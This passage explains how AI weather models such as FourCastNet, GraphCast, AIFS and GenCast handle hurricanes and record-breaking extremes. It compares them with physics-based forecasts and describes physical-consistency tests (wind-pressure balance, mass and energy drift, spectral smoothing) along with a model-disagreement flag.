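V is the speed of the wind around the storm at a distance r from the centre. Z is the height at which the air pressure has fallen to a chosen value, here 500 hPa, and ∂Z/∂r is how steeply that height rises away from the centre. Gravity is g, and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect at the storm's latitude. The left side is the inward force on each kilogram of air, and the right side is the outward force.

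At 20 degrees latitude, f is about 0.00005 per second. If a storm there has a wind of 40 m/s at 50 km from its centre, the centrifugal term is 40²/50,000 = 0.032 m/s² and the Coriolis term is 0.00005 × 40 = 0.002 m/s². Dividing their sum by g (9.8 m/s²) gives a slope of about 0.0035, so at that radius the 500 hPa level must rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre away from the centre.

If a forecast contains that wind but a gentler slope, solving the equation for V gives the wind that the gentler slope could balance.

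| Distance from centre | Forecast wind | Forecast slope | Wind that would balance the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 40 m/s | 2 m per km | 30 m/s |
| 150 km | 25 m/s | 1 m per km | 35 m/s |

Each number in this invented forecast is reasonable for a hurricane. But the forecast wind is stronger at 50 km than at 150 km, while the pressure implies the opposite, so the two do not describe the same storm. FourCastNet's forecasts had this kind of fault. The strongest wind implied by the pressure was about the right speed but too far from the centre. The balance between wind and pressure held at every distance in ERA5 but failed within about 200 km of the centre in the forecasts. The mismatch was greatest in forecasts that started from a strong storm.

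The full model also violated the balance, and any difference between it and the model trained without strong storms was within the uncertainty. A guardrail that rejected unbalanced forecasts would therefore have rejected the useful ones along with the failures. A forecast could also pass the test and still be too weak. Every wind speed has a slope that balances it, so a predicted Category 2 storm can satisfy the equation while the real storm reaches Category 5.

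Newer models also tend to predict storms that are physically consistent but too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 2025 storms in forecasts from GenCast and FGN, two ensemble models from Google DeepMind. They compared the strongest wind in each predicted storm with its lowest pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.84 for GenCast and −0.83 for FGN, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. This comparison is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, because it ignores where in the storm the winds blow. Both models tended to predict peak winds that were too weak.

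Not every AI weather model shows FourCastNet's imbalance. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GraphCast that corresponds to tropical cyclones. They amplified or reduced it during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. The predicted storm became stronger or weaker, and its wind and pressure still matched when the change was moderate. The largest increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm. But GraphCast's training data included strong hurricanes, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than those it was trained on.

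Exact balance is also too strict a standard, because the equation describes a steady storm and real storms grow and decay. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026), a study of an AI model called Bris, therefore compares an AI forecast's departures from balance with those in a physics-based forecast and in the analysis.

### Learning from storms in other oceans

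FourCastNet did much better when its training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean. It then forecast strengthening for every Category 5 test storm in that ocean, and many of the predicted storms had pressures well below 970 hPa. It did about as well as the full model for 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific. The Atlantic test is weaker evidence because it covers only four storms.

Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the model's input implicitly indicates location, which could have let the network tie strong hurricanes to particular seas. They suggest the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51 per cent of the samples removed to make the training set without strong storms, and the North Atlantic for about 9 per cent.

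Some of the same researchers found a similar effect in newer models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, studied the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the highest amount for the region in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to a review by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. Sun and colleagues attribute this success to the models learning from similar events in other regions, which they call translocation. A warning system that compared forecasts only with Dubai's own records would have marked this good forecast as suspicious. Searching the whole world for similar weather would be more informative, provided the search looked for storms that work the same way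 and didn't just match one number.

### One older model and one kind of storm

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because its code was public and it took much less compute to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast. It predicts only 20 variables, far fewer than GraphCast, and makes one forecast at a time. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because those models learn on the same principle, but they did not test any. They also did not test other hazards, such as heatwaves, where strong events may have more in common with weak ones.

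The test was also severe, because every storm in it was at least 18 hPa deeper than anything tropical in the reduced training set. A real record-breaking storm might exceed the old record by much less. The model's forecasts went about 8 hPa beyond the training set's limit, so it might do better with a storm that only slightly exceeded that limit.

Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Scher and Messori that supports the main finding. The study used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that behaves chaotically, as weather does. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly after training on all of it, but did very poorly on any part left out of the training data.

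Nobody seems to have repeated the hurricane experiment with a newer global forecast model. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) still proposes retraining without extreme events as further work. The closest equivalent is a test of StormGen, a rainfall generator described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). StormGen was trained without 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and still produced storms in the withheld range. But a user gives StormGen the first hours of rain and sets it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecast model has to predict from the weather alone that a storm will become extreme.

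A 2026 study by Chalumeau and colleagues is more favourable to AI. They found that FGN, an AI model, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they scored in 2025. FGN had learned from data that included strong hurricanes, so this result does not contradict the experiment that left them out.

*Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the broader claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, which tests on observed weather records address more directly. It also raises a statistical objection to some of those tests. If researchers select only events that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average outcome will be too low for them. Sun and colleagues selected their 20 storms by outcome, so this may partly explain why all their models underestimated the storms' strength. It can't explain why the model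 trained without strong storms underestimated it much more, because every version was tested on the same storms.

When training data contains few extreme events, developers often give those events more weight in the loss function, but this does nothing if the data contains none. Sun and colleagues see more promise in simulating strong storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes their work on active learning, in which AI helps guide the physics-based model.

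Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show another way to make such storms. By slightly changing the starting state in a weather model, they turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest synthetic training data as one use. Developers would first have to show that the storms were realistic, because a network would learn from physically impossible hurricanes as readily as from real ones.

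Adding gradient-wind balance to the loss function might make the forecasts more consistent. Sun and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for gray swans, because the full model predicted Category 5 storms fairly well without it.

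## Record-breaking heat, cold and wind, with a physics-based model as second opinion

The FourCastNet experiment made storms artificially unprecedented, but real weather also goes beyond the training data, and does so more often as the climate warms. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. They want weather services to keep running a physics-based model beside the AI one, which would give forecasters a second opinion. Two studies from October 2026 dispute part of the finding, reporting that newer AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But a less accurate model can still give a useful second opinion if it makes different mistakes.

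### What counts as a record

Zhang and colleagues took their limits from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the period used to train almost all the models. For each cell of a quarter-degree grid and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind. Any later value beyond one of these limits counts as a record. A mild January day can therefore be a heat record if it is warmer than any January day in that cell from 1979 to 2017.

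In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The researchers checked each cell twice a day, so a single heatwave could produce many records. Heat records still made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's land temperatures, so a model could do badly on all of them with little effect on its average score.

The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF makes with the IFS. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five. The results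 for 2018 were similar.

The AI models also predicted too few records. HRES predicted about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

### Errors that grow with the record

The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Two days ahead, that growth was almost linear. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but far less, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

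Suppose a town's July record is 40 °C and the model, which rarely forecasts more than that, forecasts 40 °C. The forecast is 1 °C too low if the temperature reaches 41 °C, and 6 °C too low if it reaches 46 °C. A check for impossible or unfamiliar values would pass the forecast in both cases, because the town has reached 40 °C before. Forecasters can't correct the error by adding a fixed amount either, because the right amount depends on how far the temperature will exceed the record, which nobody knows in advance.

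Running several AI models may not help much. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' predictions of records were positively correlated, and concluded that the models tend to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data. The correlation alone is weak evidence of shared errors, since any two good models will often predict the same records. But all three models underestimated records, so their agreement is a poor reason for confidence.

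### How the choice of test affects the result

Part of the growing error may come from selecting events by their outcome, as in the hurricane experiment. *Beyond the record* points out that this selection makes even a perfect forecast of the average fall short, and that the shortfall can grow as researchers select more extreme outcomes.

For example, suppose that temperatures follow a bell curve and that the forecasts explain 90 per cent of their variance. On days that turn out 12 °C warmer than normal, the forecast will on average be 10.8 °C above normal. On days that turn out 16 °C warmer, it will on average be 14.4 °C above. The shortfall grows in a straight line, from 1.2 to 1.6 °C, even though this model has no cap. The slope of that line is more informative than its straightness, because the shortfall grows by 0.1 °C for each extra degree of heat here but would grow by a whole degree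 under a strict cap.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added other tests. In one, they scored only the cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. HRES also gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records.

The choice of reference data is a more serious problem. Following common practice, the main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. *Beyond the record* also rescores the two-day-ahead forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, using each reference in turn for all the models. For heat and cold records selected from ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own analysis was the reference. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

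Zhang and colleagues had also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES's analysis, and HRES scored best. That analysis may favour HRES, but GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on the same analyses, including those for 2020, and it still did worse than HRES. The evidence against these AI models is therefore strongest for wind and more doubtful for temperature.

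How well AI models perform also depends on the definition of "extreme". *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts Zhang's results with a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, in which AI models were marginally better on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind events. Most of those events would be well short of a record.

### Newer AI ensembles

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi date from 2022 and 2023 and each produce a single forecast rather than an ensemble. Olivetti, who was not involved in Zhang's study, calls them an "older generation" in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Zhang and colleagues expected newer AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because these models are trained on the same ERA5 data.

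In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, the operational versions of GenCast and FGN, with the IFS ensemble. They tested forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. They used ensembles because, they argue, it is unfair to compare HRES with a single AI forecast when HRES shows one possible course of the weather and the AI forecast shows an average of many.

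Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every IFS member predicted, even 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the one observed.

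Wessel and colleagues also corrected the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical method based on its past errors. This cut the share of records that were higher than every member's forecast to between 9 and 16 per cent, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its scores for extremes were still worse than those of the AI ensembles. A service that wants a second opinion on heat from the IFS would benefit from correcting the forecasts first.

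The results depended on the reference data here as well. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and HRES's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When the researchers used ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the IFS did better on some scores. The researchers then compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations. About 51 per cent of station records exceeded the forecasts of every member of the AI ensembles, compared with about 62 per cent for the IFS. The AI ensembles' advantage was smaller in this comparison, but the evidence for it is better because neither AI model had trained directly on the station readings.

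In *Beyond the record*, four AI ensembles all scored better than the IFS ensemble for heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference. For heat two days ahead, they scored 18 to 34 per cent better at the old record and 55 to 62 per cent better at a threshold far beyond it. But only 28 readings passed that higher threshold, and the gains came largely from fewer false alarms. On the heat records that actually occurred, WeatherNext 2 was about 3 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble. The AI ensembles' advantage may also come partly from taking the record limits from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of the IFS. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast did worse than the IFS ensemble throughout.

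These results make it hard to argue that AI models in general cannot forecast record heat. The models may still have trouble with conditions beyond their training data, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, but any such trouble does not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Neither study covers hurricanes or extreme rain.

### A simple disagreement rule

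Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model but do not specify how forecasters should compare them. One simple rule is to flag a forecast when the two models differ by much more than usual. Let A be the AI forecast and P the physics-based one. From past forecasts for the same place, season and lead time, a program computes the average of A − P, called b, and its standard deviation, s. It flags the new forecast if

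|A − P − b| > k × s.

Subtracting b allows for a steady offset, as when the AI model is always half a degree cooler in a certain valley. The multiple k sets how unusual a difference must be before the program flags it. In the invented cases below, the old record is 40 °C, b is zero, s is 1.5 °C and k is 3, so the program flags differences above 4.5 °C.

| Case | AI forecast | Physics-based forecast | Actual temperature | Flag? |
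|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model misses a large record | 40 °C | 45 °C | 45 °C | Yes |
| AI model misses a small record | 40 °C | 42 °C | 42 °C | No |
| Physics-based model is wrong | 36 °C | 41 °C | 36 °C | Yes |
| Both start from the same faulty state | 40 °C | 41 °C | 45 °C | No |

If the AI model forecasts a value near the old record and the physics-based model is right, their forecasts differ by about the margin of the new record. The rule therefore works best for the largest records, where the AI models in Zhang's study had their largest errors. It misses the small record in the second row, but the AI forecast there is only 2 °C too low.

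A flag does not show which model is wrong. In the third row, a forecaster who automatically switched to the physics-based model would warn of a heatwave that never came. The London case is similar, since the AI ensembles were closer to the truth there. With ensembles, a program could compare their probabilities of a new record and flag a difference such as 2 per cent versus 30 per cent.

Choosing k means balancing missed errors against false alarms. If the differences follow a bell curve, k = 3 flags 0.27 per cent of forecasts. On Zhang's grid of 244,450 land cells, that is about 660 cells at each forecast time even in ordinary weather, and k = 2 would flag about 11,000. Neighbouring cells tend to differ together, so a program could group them into regions and send only the largest regions to a meteorologist. For rain and snow, the program would also have to compare regional totals, because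 a small shift in a storm's position produces large differences in single cells.

The rule becomes less useful further ahead, because forecasts from two good models differ more as the days pass. If their usual difference reaches 3 °C by day seven, the program will not flag any difference smaller than 9 °C.

The last row is the most worrying because both models are badly wrong and nearly agree. AIFS and the IFS start from the same analysis, which draws on about 60 million observations, according to Arcfield Weather's *Artificial intelligence (AI) making strides in the world of weather forecasting*. If the soil in that analysis is much too wet before a heatwave, both models could forecast temperatures that are too low, because evaporation from wet soil cools the air. An error in the analysis raises a flag only if the models react to it differently, as they presumably did when the soil moisture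 caused AIFS to predict rain from a clear sky.

AI models can also pick up faults from the physics-based model through their training data. Wessel and colleagues found that the IFS ensemble's probabilities for extreme heat are less reliable at night than by day. The AI ensembles showed the same pattern more weakly, and may have learned it from the reanalysis they were trained on.

NOAA makes its own analysis of the starting state for its physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), so comparing forecasts with the GFS could reveal an error in ECMWF's analysis. The comparison would be less likely to reveal a faulty satellite reading that both centres had used.

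### Two American snowstorms

Single events get more attention than statistics, but the results are mixed. In a review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. People often cite two later snowstorms as examples for and against AI.

On 21 January 2025, heavy snow fell along the US Gulf Coast. New Orleans got 8.0 inches (20 cm), almost three times its previous one-day record of 2.7 inches from 1963, according to the University of Maryland's *Arctic Blast Brings Rare Snow to Gulf Coast, Southeast* (2025). Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan report in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that AIFS forecast the snow accurately four days ahead. They call the snowfall roughly a once-in-100-years event and take the forecast as a sign that the model has learned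 some atmospheric physics rather than just reproducing its training data.

The forecast is good evidence that AIFS can predict something a region has hardly ever seen, although 20 cm of snow is ordinary further north and the model may have applied what it had learned there. The case doesn't show that AIFS did better than physics-based models, which gave an earlier sign of the storm. Sperry's email of 12 January, *Euro Model, January 20 thru January 22* (2025), pointed to ECMWF and GFS forecasts of a winter storm in the region eight or nine days later, although he expected ice.

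The second storm hit the north-eastern United States from 22 to 24 February 2026 and left nearly 20 inches (50 cm) of snow in New York's Central Park. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* (2026) reports that the GFS consistently predicted a major storm, while forecasts from AI models were less certain. A blog post written during the storm, *How AI Beat the Old Guard* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. On 17 February, five days before the storm, AIFS forecast heavy snow for New York, while ECMWF's physics-based model forecast no storm.

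The two accounts are compatible, because they compare AI with different physics-based models. The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026) judges the GFS the best overall. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted far too little snow and rain, even six hours ahead. AIFS did somewhat better, but it lost its early signal on the night of 17 February and did not fully recover until the 20th. According to Putman and Partyka's *NASA's GEOS Model Captures Northeast Blizzard Structure Days in Advance* (2026), a third physics-based model, GEOS, captured the storm's structure up to 61 hours before its peak.

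Later accounts, such as Simon's *AI and weather forecasts* (2026), leave out the poor forecast from the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, and link the AI models' uncertainty to a lack of similar past storms. The blizzard is poor evidence for that explanation, because the IFS computes the weather from equations and does not need earlier examples of a storm, yet it did worse than AIFS.

Comparing AIFS with the IFS on 17 February would have flagged New York, and the AI forecast would have been the better one. After AIFS lost its signal, the two ECMWF models might have agreed too closely to raise a flag, but adding the GFS to the comparison would still have shown a large difference.

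The disagreement also delayed forecasts of heavy snow. According to Bloomberg's report, carried in full by Carrier Management (2026), many forecasters waited until Friday afternoon to predict more than a foot of snow for parts of New York. They were sceptical of the GFS because of its past performance and because its forecast differed from those of the other models. Their caution was reasonable, since the GFS did exaggerate the threat to parts of the Mid-Atlantic, but the delay left people about two days to prepare.

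### What services would lose by retiring physics-based models

The argument for retiring physics-based models is mainly financial. AI forecasts need a tiny fraction of the computing, and if they are also better at predicting record heat, paying for both becomes harder to justify. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne, quoted by Tandon, calls the computing costs of physics-based models "tremendous" but thinks Zhang's results justify them. Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, describes the study as a "warning shot" against replacing those models too quickly. According to KIT, the danger is that warnings of extreme weather could come too late or not at all.

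The results for newer ensembles weaken the argument that physics-based models are more accurate on records, but not the argument for having a second model with different faults. The newer ensembles could pair better with a physics-based model, since each may forecast records that the other misses.

A physics-based model forecasts the coming days and weeks, and it also supplies the short forecast that goes into each analysis. A service that stopped only the longer forecasts could still run AI models, but it would lose the second opinion. If it also stopped the short forecasts, most current AI models would have no starting state. Pinnington and colleagues note that the vast majority of AI models depend on ECMWF's reanalysis and operational analysis for both training and starting states. Developers who want to train AI models on storms beyond the historical record would also need physics-based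 models to simulate them.

A small weather service could save money by using another centre's physics-based forecasts as its second opinion, as long as several centres keep their own models. If the United States had relied on ECMWF's physics-based model in February 2026 instead of running its own, its forecasters would not have had the most consistent early warning of the blizzard.

Cutting observing networks would do more damage, because both kinds of model depend on them. ECMWF's prototype that forecasts from observations alone would not need an analysis, but it would rely on the instruments even more directly. Observations are also needed to check which model was right. When two ECMWF datasets disagreed about which heat records had occurred in 2022, Wessel and colleagues used station readings to help judge which ensemble had forecast them better. If two models both forecast 40 °C because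 they share a faulty starting state, a thermometer reading of 45 °C may be the first sign of the error.

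## Testing five weather models against the laws of physics

Forecasters can also check a forecast against physical laws. For example, air does not vanish, and a strong wind needs a steep change in pressure to sustain it. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) present software that applies nine such tests, and they ran it on a year of forecasts from four AI models and HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi became less realistic as their forecasts went on. A forecast can also fail by obeying an idealised law too closely. Some of the rankings change with the data used for comparison.

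The forecasts came from WeatherBench 2, a public archive. Each started at midnight UTC on one of the 366 days of 2020 and ran for ten days. Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi rely entirely on neural networks. The fourth AI model, Google's NeuralGCM, is a hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid to resolve. The main reference was ERA5.

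### Air, water and energy

The mass of dry air in the atmosphere hardly changes in ten days. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air above, so the mass of air over each square metre is the surface pressure p divided by gravity g. Subtracting the water vapour in that column, W, and adding up all the grid cells, each with area A, gives the total mass of dry air:

M = Σ A × (p/g − W).

The drift is the slope of the straight line that best fits M during the forecast, as a percentage of the starting mass per day. For GraphCast it was −0.0031 per cent a day, or −0.031 per cent in ten days. Average surface pressure is about 985 hPa, so the loss lowers it by

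985 × 0.00031 ≈ 0.3 hPa.

This is about 3 kg of the 10,000 kg of air above each square metre, or about 1.6 trillion tonnes for the whole planet, yet nobody would notice it on a weather map. Such maps often draw isobars, lines of equal pressure, 4 hPa apart. Where pressure changes by 1 hPa every 100 km, the loss would move an isobar by 30 km, about one cell of GraphCast's grid. Ordinary pressure errors at day ten are much larger, but they can be positive or negative and largely cancel in a global sum, while a steady loss does not.

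Water vapour does change within days, through evaporation and rain. The software therefore calculates its drift in the same way and subtracts the drift in ERA5. It treats total energy likewise:

E = (1/g) Σ A ∫ (c T + Φ + L q + ½(u² + v²)) dp.

The four terms are heat, the energy due to the height of the ground, the latent heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, and the energy of the wind. Here c is the heat capacity of air, T is its temperature, q is water vapour, and u and v are the eastward and northward wind speeds. The integral adds up the layers of air by pressure. FuXi is missing from the results because the archive has no humidity data for it.

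| Drift over ten days (% per day) | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 |
| Water vapour | −0.1014 | −0.2703 | +0.1849 | +0.0183 |
| Total energy | −0.0101 | −0.0175 | −0.0023 | +0.0029 |

Over ten days, Pangu-Weather's forecasts dried the atmosphere by 2.7 per cent relative to ERA5, and GraphCast's moistened it by 1.8 per cent. The archive lacks rain and evaporation data for some models, so the researchers could not trace where the water came from or went.

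GraphCast's total energy drifted less than that of HRES, so a physics-based model doesn't automatically do best. But GraphCast's drift was small because larger errors partly cancelled. By rough calculation, its extra water vapour added latent heat equal to about twice the net energy loss, so its other forms of energy must have fallen by about three times the net loss.

NeuralGCM's figure for dry air mostly reflects ERA5 data rather than the model. The archive has no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so the researchers used ERA5's, which determines nearly all of the calculated mass. The same substitution changed little for HRES, but HRES barely drifts anyway, so this test could not show whether using ERA5's pressure would hide a real loss.

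Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predict pressure at sea level, which the researchers converted to surface pressure using a standard temperature profile. The same conversion raised HRES's dry-air drift over the first 12 hours from 0.0004 to 0.0144 per cent a day, but left its ten-day drift at 0.0003 per cent a day. The ten-day drifts are therefore much more reliable than the 12-hour ones.

### How much detail remains

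To measure smoothing, the researchers separated the wind at 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, into waves of different lengths. The energy of the waves that fit k times around the Earth is

E(k) = ½ Σ (|û|² + |v̂|²),

where û and v̂ are the strengths of the eastward and northward wind in each wave, and the sum covers every wave with that k. Dividing by the energy in ERA5 gives the share that the forecast retains:

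R(k) = E(k) in the forecast / E(k) in ERA5.

The effective resolution is the wavelength at which R falls below 0.5 and stays there for five consecutive values of k. Energy is proportional to the square of wind speed, so half the energy corresponds to about 71 per cent of the speed.

| Effective resolution (km) | 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 |
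| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 |

The effective resolution of HRES and NeuralGCM stays at the shortest wavelength the test can measure on their grids. After 12 hours, GraphCast has about the same effective resolution as NeuralGCM, but its grid is much finer, so it has already lost detail that it could have represented.

FuXi's figure at day ten suggests an extremely smooth forecast. In fact FuXi also had too much energy at the smallest scales, which may be noise at individual grid points. Effective resolution misses this because it only records where energy runs short. The researchers therefore also compare the whole spectrum, meaning the energy at every scale. Their spectral residual is

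√(average of (log E_forecast − log E_ERA5)²).

The logarithm keeps the large waves, which hold far more energy, from outweighing the small ones. Another measure, the spectral divergence, is how far energy would have to move between scales for the forecast to match ERA5's distribution.

The choice of a 50 per cent threshold affects the ranking. At 90 per cent, NeuralGCM's effective resolution at day ten is 2,502 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,668 km. Kasteleyn and colleagues rejected that threshold partly because NeuralGCM is known to represent fine detail well, which is somewhat circular. GraphCast is smoother than Pangu-Weather at day ten with all four thresholds they tried, so that result is more reliable. The exact distances are less reliable, because a second table with the same threshold and reference gives a different figure for GraphCast, 1,251 km.

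### When a forecast is too well balanced

The remaining tests compare variables with one another. For large weather systems away from the equator and the ground, the researchers use the gradient-wind balance that Sun and colleagues tested in hurricanes, without the centrifugal term. The wind that would balance exactly, called the geostrophic wind, is

V = (g/f) × s,

where s is the slope of a surface of equal pressure and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect. At 45 degrees latitude f is about 0.0001 per second, so a surface that drops 1 metre every 5 km balances a wind of about 20 m/s.

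The software calculates the geostrophic wind everywhere except near the poles and within 10 degrees of the equator. The excess imbalance is the root mean square difference between the geostrophic wind and the forecast wind, minus the same figure for ERA5. FuXi's excess imbalance rose from 4.9 m/s at 12 hours to 28.8 m/s at day ten, while no other model's went much above 2 m/s.

The very large excess of 28.8 m/s does not necessarily mean that FuXi's winds were wrong by that much, because the test uses slopes, which magnify small irregularities. On a quarter-degree grid at 45 degrees latitude, the cells to the east and west of any cell are about 39 km apart. If noise makes the pressure surface 10 metres too high in one of them, the calculated wind changes by about 25 m/s. Noise that small would be hard to see on a weather map, where the height of the surface varies by hundreds of metres. It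 would also fit the extra energy at FuXi's smallest scales.

Hydrostatic balance connects temperature and height. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so the temperature of a layer determines how thick it is. The test measures the mismatch between the levels at 850 and 500 hPa:

ε = |(Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R T ln(850/500)|.

Φ is height multiplied by gravity, R is the gas constant for dry air, and T is the layer's average temperature with a small correction for moisture. At 265 kelvin (−8 °C), the layer should be about 4,100 metres thick, and each degree of warming should add about 15 metres. As before, the researchers take the root mean square of the mismatch and subtract the same figure for ERA5.

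| Excess imbalance at day ten | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostrophic (m/s) | +0.17 | +1.76 | +2.08 | −0.50 | +28.79 |
| Hydrostatic (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −12.26 | −19.45 | −11.92 | −33.63 |

All the hydrostatic figures are negative, so every model's output was closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5 was. FuXi had the least imbalance even though its wind and pressure no longer match, so less imbalance is not always better.

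An extreme case shows why too much balance is a fault. Suppose a model predicts a windless world in which every pressure surface is flat. The slope is zero and so is the wind, which makes the geostrophic balance perfect and the forecast useless. The real atmosphere is always slightly out of balance, particularly in storms, and smoothing removes some of that imbalance. A guardrail should therefore flag a forecast whose imbalance is far from normal in either direction:

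|excess imbalance| > tolerance.

The hydrostatic differences are small, though. GraphCast's difference is equivalent to about 2 metres of layer thickness, or 0.13 °C. Kasteleyn and colleagues note that most of the imbalance in ERA5 comes from interpolating between levels and combining observations with a model. The negative figures are consistent with smoothing, but they are weak evidence that real vertical motion has disappeared.

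The last test concerns the lapse rate, the rate at which air cools with height:

Γ = −(T₅₀₀ − T₈₅₀) / (z₅₀₀ − z₈₅₀),

where z is height in kilometres. If the air is 10 °C at 850 hPa and −15 °C at 500 hPa, 4.2 km higher, the lapse rate is about 6 °C per km. The software compares the whole range of lapse rates in a forecast with the range in ERA5, separately for the tropics and the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. All five models matched ERA5 broadly. The AI models had most trouble in the southern middle latitudes at day ten, possibly because there are fewer observations there.

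Average forecast error is a poor substitute for these tests. When the researchers compared Pangu-Weather's error each day with its physical measures for that day, the error explained at most 21 per cent of the variation in any measure, and usually less than 5 per cent.

### The reference changes the ranking

HRES looks less realistic when compared with ERA5 than with its own analysis. The analysis has more fine detail than ERA5, so HRES appears to create energy at small scales when ERA5 is the reference. Its spectral residual at 12 hours was 0.71 against ERA5 and 0.05 against the analysis. GraphCast's residual rose from 1.41 against ERA5 to 2.05 against the analysis, because it had learned ERA5's smoother winds.

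Some rankings also reversed when the reference changed. At day ten, GraphCast had a better spectral residual than FuXi when measured against ERA5, but a worse one when measured against the analysis. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM matched ERA5's lapse rates better than HRES did, but HRES did better when the reference was its own analysis.

As in the tests on record temperatures, neither reference is neutral. Changes during a forecast are more dependable. GraphCast's effective resolution at day ten was 1,127 km with one reference and 1,098 km with the other, and its dry-air drift was the same with both.

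### Fine detail that may be noise

To avoid smoothing, the ensemble model GenCast starts each forecast step with a field of random noise and gradually turns it into a weather map. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast's forecasts for 2021 with ECMWF's physics-based ones. In features smaller than about 400 km, the physics-based forecasts lost energy as the days passed, as they should, because the atmosphere dissipates energy at small scales. GenCast's forecasts gained energy at these scales, and their energy spectrum was too flat from the first step.

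To find out what this energy was, the researchers divided the wind into a part that rotates and a part that spreads out or converges. The two parts were equally strong at GenCast's small scales, as they are in random noise. The researchers also mapped where the wind's energy changes sharply. The edges of the jet stream should appear as thin, crisp lines, but GenCast produced a texture that *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the study, compares to static on an old television.

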